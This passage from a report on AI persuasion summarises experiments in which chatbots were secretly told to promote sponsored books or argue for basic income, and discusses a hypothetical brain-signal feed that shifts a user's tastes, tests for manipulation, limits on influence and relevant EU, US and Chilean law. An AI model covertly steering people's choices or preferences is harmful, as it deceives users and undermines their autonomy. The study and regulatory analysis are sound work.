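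| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

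The last column shows what share of the books a person named as promoted really were promoted, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed nothing counts as zero.

Afterwards, participants could exchange their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real interest in the books they promoted. But about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most may not have cared much which book they got. In that case, the chatbot could have changed their choice without making them want the book more. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

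None of these experiments found a lasting change in what people wanted. The second donation was the closest they came to testing for one, and the effect had disappeared by then.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

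For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. It argued against the person's existing view. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot. The researchers randomly chose 632 of those people to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, which about four in five of them answered. They compared this group with controls who chatted about something unrelated.

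| Method | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The hidden argument would move an average person from the 50th to the 51st percentile, while the open conversation would move them to the 64th. The 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

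The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version, but by the end 40 percent had still never seen a mention. When the subject came up, the sentences about it totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

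Timing explains part of the gap between the two methods. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people might have seen the hidden arguments weeks before being surveyed. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as that of conversations with GPT-4o had, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month. That is still about twice the estimated effect of 0.068 among people who actually received the hidden argument. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore does not show how long either effect lasted.

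The experiment found no sign that small nudges add up, which is one fear about hidden influence. The effect did not clearly grow across weekly surveys, and people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than the rest. But even they received fewer than two persuasive conversations each on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dozens.

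Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The chatbot that secretly promoted books had a substantial effect on its users, who had all come to choose a book. In an earlier test on the voters' platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been secretly told to present it favourably. Views of social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and by 0.10 three weeks later. Hidden persuasion appears to work better when people are already discussing the subject at some length.

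This makes the result less reassuring about feeds. A chatbot has to wait for Ruth to mention money, but her video app can show her a clip about it at any time. Seven weeks of X's algorithm shifted people's views by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times as much as the hidden instruction did, although the questions and participants differed.

The instruction also stayed the same for all eight weeks, and the chatbot did not learn which remarks changed people's minds, as a system rewarded for persuasion could. A system rewarded for engagement might have learned to drop the subject. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were more likely to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They also said they were less willing to keep using it, though they had sent about as many messages as the control group. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in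 large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that chatbots persuade less when people see them as politically biased.

### What personal data adds

The Levers researchers tested three ways of tailoring arguments to the person. They gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, or used the same details to select replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

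Some studies have found larger benefits from tailoring. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found that the model was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which messages matched to people's personalities were more effective in marketing and politics. The Levers result deserves more weight for political conversations because it is based on far more people and several methods, but tailoring may matter more for purchases than for political opinions.

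Akbulut and colleagues also asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. For a company that wants people to come back, getting them to talk to the chatbot every day may therefore matter more than knowing a lot about them.

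These results suggest that a headset would add little to a chatbot's persuasive power if it revealed only stable traits, such as a tendency to worry. It might add more if it showed how a person responded to each argument.

### Feedback during the conversation

The closest test of turn-by-turn feedback used text. For some conversations in the Levers experiments, the researchers added a reward model, a second AI model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in opinion. After each participant message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model used the conversation so far to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

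Choosing among draft replies added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, more than five times what personal data added. For commercial models it added only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Some of the gain may also have come from picking replies that would work on almost anyone, rather than from responding to the individual.

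The reward model could only estimate from the text whether an argument was working. If Ruth types "fair enough", she may be convinced or she may want to end the conversation. With a brain signal that distinguished the two, the system could better choose whether to continue with an argument or try another. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) explores whether software trained to detect agreement and mental effort in controlled tasks can also do so while people talk to an AI. It proposes using the signals as feedback for the AI, but its system did not try to persuade anyone.

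No published experiment appears to have given a persuasive chatbot live brain signals. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closest. Its chatbot secretly adapted its arguments to physiological signals from the person it was talking to. The study treats the chatbot's perceived persuasiveness and the shift in people's opinions as separate outcomes, because the two can differ. In earlier studies of conversations about charity, changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust in it but did not consistently change their decisions about donating. A company that tuned such a system to seem convincing would therefore not necessarily make it better at changing people's minds.

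Even an accurate signal could only help a chatbot choose among the replies it was able to write. If all 12 drafts made much the same case, knowing exactly how Ruth felt about the last message would hardly change the next one. The signal would be more useful if the drafts used different strategies, such as giving statistics, telling a story or asking her what she thought.

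## Telling manipulation from ordinary influence, and limits a designer could set

Teachers, friends and advertisements all change what people want, but few people would call all of this manipulation. A safeguard therefore needs a test that separates manipulation from ordinary influence, and researchers disagree about what that test should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. These definitions suit chatbots, which can lie or argue fairly, but they are harder to apply to a system that only chooses what someone sees.

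Suppose Ruth buys a headset that works with a film service. She likes comedies and has rarely watched horror. The service is rewarded for holding her attention, which the headset measures, and frightening scenes hold it well. Over six months, its suggestions move from comedies to thrillers and then to horror. By the end, Ruth chooses horror most nights, even when she picks from a friend's DVDs without the service's suggestions, so her preference has changed. Whether the service manipulated her depends on which test for manipulation is used.

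### Covertness

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think manipulation probably requires it, because people cannot consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if not.

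Ruth knows that she is wearing a headset, and she clicked past a notice saying that the service uses her brain signals to personalise its suggestions. She does not know that it has been moving her towards horror. Its engineers may not know either, since they chose the reward but not how the system would maximise it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle how much a person must know for influence not to count as covert. Nearly every recommender would be covert if Ruth had to understand how it makes its decisions, but the notice would be enough if she only had to know that the service was operating. Asking her whether the service has changed her is unreliable too, because the question itself can prompt people to say yes.

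Manipulation can also be open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work on someone who sees what is happening. Even if the service told Ruth that it was showing her horror because fear kept her watching, the habit might continue. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made only a small difference to what people chose. Disclosure is still worth having because it lets people who object leave, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

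### Incentive and intent

A system has an incentive to change someone if the change would increase its reward in training. Designers can look for such an incentive before anyone puts on the headset by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In Ruth's case, one arrow runs from the suggestions to her tastes, another from her tastes to her later attention, and a third from her attention to the reward. Because this path passes through her tastes, the service can gain by changing them.

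The test also catches systems that people want. Carroll and colleagues describe software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve pupils' results. It has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it did not do so. Someone could likewise ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. An incentive also doesn't show that a system has acted on it, and a system without one can still change someone by accident.

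Intent is a narrower idea. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. In some of the work they review, a system counts as an agent when it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Engineers could test the film service this way by retraining it on a simulated Ruth who comes to like horror through romances instead of thrillers. If the service switched to romances, it would be adapting to preserve its influence. If it kept showing thrillers, the original shift would look more like an accident.

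Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much it should count. They may also fail to recognise a plan inside the software, which need not represent Ruth's tastes separately from her beliefs or mood. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Nobody at the film company wanted Ruth to like horror, but a company that rewards its software for months of measured attention could foresee that some customers' tastes would move towards whatever held their attention. Investigators could judge whether the company took enough care more easily than they could identify a plan in the software, though they would still have to decide whether the change in tastes was bad.

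### Harm

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, distinguishes manipulation from ordinary influence by whose interests the influence mainly serves, so detecting influence is not enough to identify manipulation. If Ruth now sleeps badly while the company sells more subscriptions, both approaches count against the service. If she has joined a horror film club and made friends there, the case is less clear, because the change has served her as well as the company.

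Somebody has to decide what makes Ruth better off, which is easy enough for lost sleep, harder for a taste in films and harder still for a change in her politics. Influence that bypasses judgement can also pass a harm test. For example, many more people register as organ donors when they must opt out rather than opt in, partly because changing a default takes effort. Many would call the result good, but Carroll and colleagues note that one could still see harm in overriding people's deliberation.

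Small harms can also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who stays on a platform against their own wishes and misses a chance to do the laundry. This hardly matters once, but repeated often enough it can amount to years of lost time. A company would miss almost all of this harm if it assessed each film separately.

### How she would have changed anyway

Deciding whether Ruth would have been better off without the service requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The simulated penalty on preference shifts used two baselines for this: the user's initial preferences and a feed that picks items at random. If Ruth's initial preferences are the baseline, every change in her preferences counts against the service, including one caused by a documentary that corrected a mistaken belief.

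Carroll and colleagues ask what the absence of a recommender should mean. It could mean random suggestions, the newest items first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and the choice could change the conclusion about Ruth. Without any film service, she might have spent her evenings playing the guitar. With random suggestions from a catalogue full of horror, she might have acquired some taste for it anyway. If a competitor's service would have converted her to horror just as fast, comparing the two would show no influence, so an industry in which every company manipulated its customers could pass the test.

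The path Ruth would have taken unaided may also be a bad one. If she had been drinking more every evening until horror films distracted her, the test would count her improvement as a departure from that path. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge in *Constructive Alignment* that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path includes harms such as addiction.

### What she wants to want

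Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They would also consult Ruth's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. If she enjoys horror but wishes she didn't, it is a guilty pleasure. She might still not want to lose her taste for it, so her wishes about her future tastes are a separate matter. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about how their tastes change. Ruth might be glad for a friend to introduce her to horror but object to a headset doing it.

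The two researchers suggest asking for consent before a change happens, much as film classification warns viewers about content. The service might tell Ruth that people who watch these ten films often come to want more horror, and ask whether to continue. But the service would have to predict the films' effects on Ruth, not just describe their content, and nobody has measured such effects well enough to predict them reliably.

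The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason to give these wishes special weight. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are much the same as meta-preferences. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to be moved by that desire, and so is a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". When people act on desires they identify with, their will is their own. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, calls this match volitional alignment and treats it, along with self-understanding, as part of authenticity, or being true to oneself.

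Brown argues that recommenders undermine volitional alignment because they learn from behaviour, which reveals little about second-order desires, or what people want to want. On this account, the service acts against Ruth if it keeps her watching films she wishes she did not want to watch, but not if she has embraced that desire. Yet second-order desires also change, sometimes for the better. In one of Brown's examples, Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people and wants to explore that side of himself. A feed that followed only his stated wishes might never have prompted him to consider this.

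In another example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she behaves like one and limits contact with her conservative relatives. She may have been shown the posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices, including what makes one user "similar" to another. Without an explanation, Ruth might decide that her brain had revealed a hidden love of horror when the headset had only detected that loud noises startled her.

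The service could also change Ruth's meta-preferences. If it showed her admired directors praising horror until she felt proud of her new taste, she would answer every question about her wishes in the service's favour. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could do this and say that nobody knows how easily, though they consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. The company could record Ruth's wishes before she first wore the headset, but holding her to them would also stop her from changing her mind for good reasons. Asking how she feels about her meta-preferences has the same problem, because the service could influence those feelings too.

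Meta-preferences still seem the best guide to whether a change is welcome, since they come from the person affected. But a safeguard based on meta-preferences also has to limit how far the system can change them.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. Their model of preferences has several layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments and values, so the limit can cover what Ruth wants to want as well as what she wants tonight. It compares the system with a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

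gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and with the reference policy

The designer sets a maximum gap, δ, and a total budget, B:

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

Suppose Ruth would choose horror 10 percent of the time under the reference policy, and the service raises her actual rate from there by 2 percentage points a week for ten weeks. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20, and the weekly gaps add up to 1.10. If the maximum gap δ is 0.15 and the budget B is 1, the service exceeds δ in week eight and B in week ten.

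Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far Ruth can be from the reference at any moment. A jump of 14 points in a single week would be within the maximum. To limit speed, a designer would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. The budget also counts a lasting change again every week, so a 2-point shift that lasted a year would use 1.04 and exceed it. Because the formula compares averages, a service that was equally likely to make Ruth love horror or avoid it could show no gap.

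A designer could correct these problems, but would still have to choose the distance measure, the reference policy and the size of both limits, which the paper does not specify. The paper also proposes that people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. Ruth would readily do so if she had been fully converted, which is why the limit on influence matters.

The workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* sets out its idea formally but does not test it by experiment or simulation. The nearest evidence comes from the simulation of a penalty on preference shifts.

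### Neuroadaptive overfitting and slow-fast design

Another approach avoids measuring preferences and checks progress towards goals that a user or clinician has set in advance. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, applies it to assistive and medical devices in which AI completes sentences, steadies a robotic arm or adjusts stimulation. Such a device may adapt to whatever is easy to measure, such as how quickly the user accepts its suggestions, and become worse at what the user wanted it for. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. It occurs when, as the assistance adapts:

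change in short-term measure > 0, while change in lasting goal < 0

A speech device might produce fluent sentences faster while those sentences drift away from what the user means. A rehabilitation robot might help a patient complete more exercises but with less effort, so the patient learns less. The definition applies only if the assistance changes over repeated use, so a device that has always helped too much does not count. The problem must also come from the assistance and not from misread brain signals. Nagarajan suggests separating the two with experiments that keep the decoded signals the same and vary only the assistance.

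Nagarajan does not discuss entertainment, but Ruth's film service would fit the pattern if she gave it more attention while making less progress on a goal she had set, such as practising the guitar. This would be easier to establish than whether horror is good for her, provided she set the goal before the service began to influence her.

The proposed remedy is a gate, a supervisory layer that controls how freely the AI can act. That freedom depends on the evidence from the brain, how uncertain that evidence is, the stakes, the user's fatigue and the goals set in advance. When the evidence is clear and the stakes are low, the device acts at once, for instance by completing a word. When uncertainty is moderate, it offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation. When a mistake could be serious, it requires explicit confirmation, leaves more of the effort to the user or hands back control.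 In Ruth's case, the service might adjust the volume immediately but need her explicit agreement to change the mix of genres.

Slow-fast design separates fast assistance from slow assistance, and a designer could also separate fast learning from slow learning. For example, the headset could adjust to a loose electrode within seconds but revise its estimate of Ruth's tastes only once a month, with her approval.

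### Evidence from people using neural interfaces

Nagarajan proposes experiments but reports no data. Madduri, Orsborn and colleagues at the University of Washington have tested the effect of an algorithm's learning speed. In their experiment, 14 people followed a target with a cursor that they moved by tensing their forearm muscles. *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, describes the set-up. A decoder, the software that turned signals from 64 electrodes into cursor movements, recalibrated itself every 20 seconds. When the decoder adapted faster, people performed worse and changed their own muscle strategy less.

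Slower software may therefore be easier to use but no less influential. This experiment did not test tastes, but if the same were true of them, a gradual move towards horror might change Ruth more than an abrupt one.

Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the team could predict how changes to the algorithm would affect performance, and found that properties of the interface could nudge users' behaviour. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) questions what the experiment reveals about the users. The team estimated each person's strategy from the task on the screen and the person's muscle signals, but the decoder also affects where the cursor goes, and so what the person responds to. The estimate can therefore change when the strategy has not, and Waggoner proves that a change in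 strategy can also leave the estimate unchanged.

A film service has the same problem, because Ruth's choices depend on the films it offers as well as on her tastes. Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder to separate the two influences. The film service could occasionally offer Ruth a random menu and see whether she still picked horror. The results would also help a designer estimate the gap that bounded influence is meant to limit.

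In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want. Thirty healthy adults directed robots in a simulated kitchen using EEG, eye tracking and muscle signals. They steered the robot themselves with the least automation, chose the destination, object and action with shared control, and chose only the food or drink with full automation.

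People found full automation faster, easier and less work. They reported the weakest sense of control when they steered the robot themselves, and similar levels under shared control and full automation. In earlier studies, users had felt less in control under full automation. Noisy EEG may be part of the reason people felt less in control when steering, since giving more commands gives the system more chances to misread one. A gate that required frequent confirmation through an unreliable headset could also weaken users' sense of control.

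### Who would adopt these limits

Makers of medical devices have the clearest reason to check for neuroadaptive overfitting. Clinics want stroke patients to recover, not just complete exercises, so evidence of lasting results would help a manufacturer sell its device. Companies that make wristbands for controlling computers also have a reason to slow their software's adaptation if fast adaptation makes a cursor harder to use. Gillam reports that Meta's Reality Labs Research helped fund the Washington experiment. This funding suggests commercial interest in devices that adapt to their users, though not necessarily in limits on influence.

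A film service that makes its money from viewers' attention would have much less reason to limit itself. If Ruth wanted to watch less, respecting her wish would reduce her viewing time, and Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms' interests conflict directly with some meta-preferences. The simulated penalty on preference shifts also reduced engagement. Companies also have little incentive to let outsiders check their systems, because proof of manipulation would damage them.

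Customers could exert some pressure in the other direction. In the phone experiment, people were willing to give up a little money to keep their time limits. But Brown cites research showing that many people ignore the controls platforms already offer. So a company might add a "less horror" button, which would cost it little if few people pressed it, but resist a binding limit on how far it could change customers' tastes.

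## Laws already in force, applied to one political case

A company may have a legal reason to limit its influence even if it has no commercial one. The laws most relevant to a feed ranked by brain signals cover AI, personal data, online platforms and political advertising. A hypothetical case shows how far these laws apply.

### The headset and the campaign

A company sells an EEG headset that works with its own short-video app. Software turns the wearer's brain signals into an attention score, and the app ranks clips by how well they keep that score high. In the month before a national election, a party's campaign pays the company to show the party's clips at receptive moments. The software inserts a clip when a wearer's score is high and steady. The clips are truthful and carry the party's name.

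Ruth wears the headset most evenings. She has accepted terms of use which say that her brain signals "personalise" the app, but nobody has told her about the timing. She had planned to vote for another party but changes her mind.

The case assumes that the company can make political clips more persuasive by using brain signals to time them. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the assumption may be wrong.

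### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice must meet four conditions to fall under the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the most detailed official interpretation of the ban.

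One condition is that somebody supplies or uses an AI system. The company does both, provided that a trained model computes the attention score.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Truthful clips that carry the party's name are probably not deceptive. Subliminal techniques typically use images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, and Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* points out that many scientists doubt such messages work. Ruth sees and hears the clips clearly. However, the Commission also describes influence as subliminal when people are unaware of it or do not know how it works, which might cover the hidden timing.

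The term "purposefully manipulative" fits better. In its guidelines, the Commission says such techniques often exploit circumstances that make people easier to influence. In an example similar to Ruth's case, an advertiser secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, and promoting a political party instead of a product would not obviously change that.

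The headset itself does not make the practice illegal. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 29*) mentions "machine-brain interfaces" because they give a system more control over what people see and hear. The guidelines give the example of a game that secretly trains players' brains to reveal information such as bank details, but state that the ban does not target brain interfaces in general.

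Telling Ruth about the timing would help the company, because the ban does not cover open persuasion that people freely accept. But it might not be a complete defence, since the recital also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist.

The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so intent is not required. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulation in training, as the simulated recommenders did, unless the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions. Here the company sells a campaign the chance to reach users when they are receptive, so an aim to influence voters is easy to show.

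The size of the influence is harder to establish. The Commission requires a substantial impact, though an authority can act on evidence that the system is capable of having one. The most similar experiments, on X's algorithm and on chatbots supporting a presidential candidate, found modest average effects. If clips timed to brain signals had effects of that size, most wearers would still vote as they had planned.

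The ban is also limited to effects on behaviour and decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* urged lawmakers in 2023 to add preferences, because preferences and behaviour shape each other. The guidelines partly address this by mentioning the formation of opinions and beliefs. But the ban would not cover a system that made Ruth fonder of a party without being likely to change any decision.

The distortion must come from an appreciable loss of Ruth's ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Ruth knows what the parties offer but not what the app is doing. However, she has weeks to read other views and talk to friends. Authorities would normally consider an average member of the targeted group, though they can examine one person's case when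 the manipulation is highly personalised.

A complaint would probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Harm to society can make these worse, but the effects on individuals must still be material and significant. A changed vote fits none of the four. A complainant could point to the scale of the campaign and to the Act's stated aim of protecting democracy, but under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. If the app kept people awake until they became ill, that could count as harm, but the campaign's clips would not have caused it.

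### Rules that need no proof of harm

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act also prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, without requiring significant harm. The guidelines treat EEG as a possible source of biometric data, even when nobody uses it to identify a person. One of the guidelines' examples is a platform that infers users' political opinions from the photographs they upload and sends them matching political messages.

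A list of people whose attention rises for one party's clips may closely resemble a list of that party's supporters, so the company could argue only weakly that it infers attention and not opinion. It would probably be breaking the law if it used such a list to decide who should receive the campaign's clips, but probably not if it treated every wearer alike and changed only the timing.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. The guidelines treat software that detects students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, so the attention score probably qualifies. Detecting fatigue does not, because the Act classes fatigue as a physical state. A company might therefore avoid these rules if it waited until Ruth was tired rather than until she was attentive.

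Most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were postponed by Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. For this kind of system the delay is 16 months, to December 2027. The amendment also added two bans, which Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* describes as concerning sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

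### Political advertising and sensitive data

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, is the European law that best fits the case. Osborne Clarke (2025), a law firm, notes that it covers political advertisements in any medium, wherever the sponsor is based. It therefore covers a paid clip in a headset app. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the company must label the clip and state who paid, how much and, if it used targeting, which audience it targeted.

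Stricter rules apply if the company uses personal data to target or deliver the clip. The regulation's preamble, as given in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900*, describes delivery techniques as using personal data to increase an advertisement's "circulation, reach or visibility". The company waits for Ruth's attention to make sure she notices the clip, so it would probably struggle to argue that its timing makes the clip more persuasive without showing it to more people. The software also withholds the clip from anyone whose score is too low, which resembles targeting.

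If the stricter rules apply, the company must meet three conditions:

- It must have collected the data from the wearer.
- The wearer must have given explicit consent, separately, for political advertising.
- It must not build profiles from special categories of data, such as data on health or political opinions.

It must also leave out anyone it knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age.

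The case as described does not meet the second condition, because Ruth agreed only to general terms about personalisation. No one has to show that the clips changed her vote or harmed her. The company could add a clear request for consent, and the preamble says that people who refuse should still have an equivalent service. But consent would not cure a breach of the third condition. Explicit consent can usually justify using special categories of data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, but the political advertising rules remove that exception.

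The legality of a fully open version depends on whether an attention score from EEG belongs to a special category of data under the GDPR. The GDPR's list does not include neural data, but it does include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. That condition makes its coverage of biometric data narrower than the AI Act's definition. An EEG recording can contain signs of epilepsy, so there is a good argument that the recording is health data. The argument is weaker for a score that measures only how attentive a healthy person was at a given moment, particularly if the software discards the recording immediately. The company's safest course would be to keep brain signals out of political advertising.

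The GDPR applies to the rest of the app too. It limits the reuse of data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and it lets people withdraw consent and object to direct marketing. These rules limit how a company can use the surplus recordings that many devices collect.

### Deceptive design and feeds without profiling

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. This rule concerns the design of the screen, such as a consent page that hides the button for refusing. It does not apply where the GDPR or consumer law already covers the practice, so regulators would probably treat a misleading request for brain data under those laws. Platforms must also explain the main factors in their recommendations, and they may not target advertisements using profiles based on special categories of data. Whether this advertising ban applies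 again depends on how the law classifies the attention score.

The largest platforms must offer users at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. With that option, Ruth could keep the app and stop it from ranking clips by her brain signals. But the duty covers only services that regulators have designated as very large, which average at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A new headset company would be far smaller. If it showed only clips it had licensed, its app might not count as an online platform, because the Act's definition depends on storing and publishing material on users' behalf.

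### Four American states and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law. By the end of 2025, four states had added neural data to their privacy laws, and the last of these amendments took effect in July 2026.

| State | In force since | What the law protects | What a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if the company uses or intends to use them for identification | Any processing, because the company needs consent first |
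| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data | Uses beyond what the service reasonably requires, but only by objecting |
| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not physical effects such as pupil size or movement | Collection and use, and separately most disclosure to others and uses beyond the main purpose |
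| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Any processing, because the company needs consent first |

EEG measures the brain directly, so it meets the basic definition in every state. Connecticut's law would not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals to the hand. Colorado's condition about identification could still exclude Ruth's headset, since the company wants to track her attention rather than identify her.

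In California, the company could use Ruth's signals for advertising until she told it to stop. She could then object to the political timing but keep the ranking by attention, if a buyer would expect the product to include ranking. The company might reply that her right to object covers only data used to infer a person's characteristics, and that a momentary score is not a characteristic. Montana gives her the clearest choice, because political timing goes beyond the headset's main purpose and would need separate consent.

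Rules on selling or sharing data would not help Ruth much in any of the four states, because the campaign buys moments of attention and never receives a recording or a score. The states' laws also do not limit how a company may influence someone who has agreed to the use of their data. If Ruth accepted a clear request, the company could time the clips as precisely as it liked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (2026) that these powers can extend to the collection, use and sharing of neural data. A deception claim is more promising here than an unfairness claim. The company told Ruth that her signals would personalise the app but did not mention the paid political timing. Knowing about it might well have affected her decision to buy the headset. The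 FTC would not have to prove that her vote had changed.

An unfairness case would be harder. The agency would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. This raises the same difficulty as the European requirement of significant harm. Antonopoulos also notes that the FTC applies these tests case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. The agency's rule on breaches of health data probably covers some neural data, but it mainly requires companies to report unauthorised disclosures, and here the company uses the data itself.

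### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary legislation.

The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, an EEG company. He used the free version of its software, which stored his recordings on the company's servers but did not let him export them. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court ruled unanimously for Girardi, finding that Emotiv had violated his mental integrity and privacy. It held that using the data for research required separate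 express consent, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to review the device.

Ruth would have a strong claim in Chile on the same grounds, since agreeing to personalisation is not specific consent to political advertising. She would not have to wait for the detailed legislation, because Girardi brought his case directly under the constitution. However, Emotiv had not tried to influence Girardi, so the ruling does not settle whether timing a message by someone's brain activity violates their mental integrity. Chilean judgments also bind only the parties to the case. *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* (Colarocco, 2026) describes the follow-up to the amendment as uneven.

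### Whether European law has a gap

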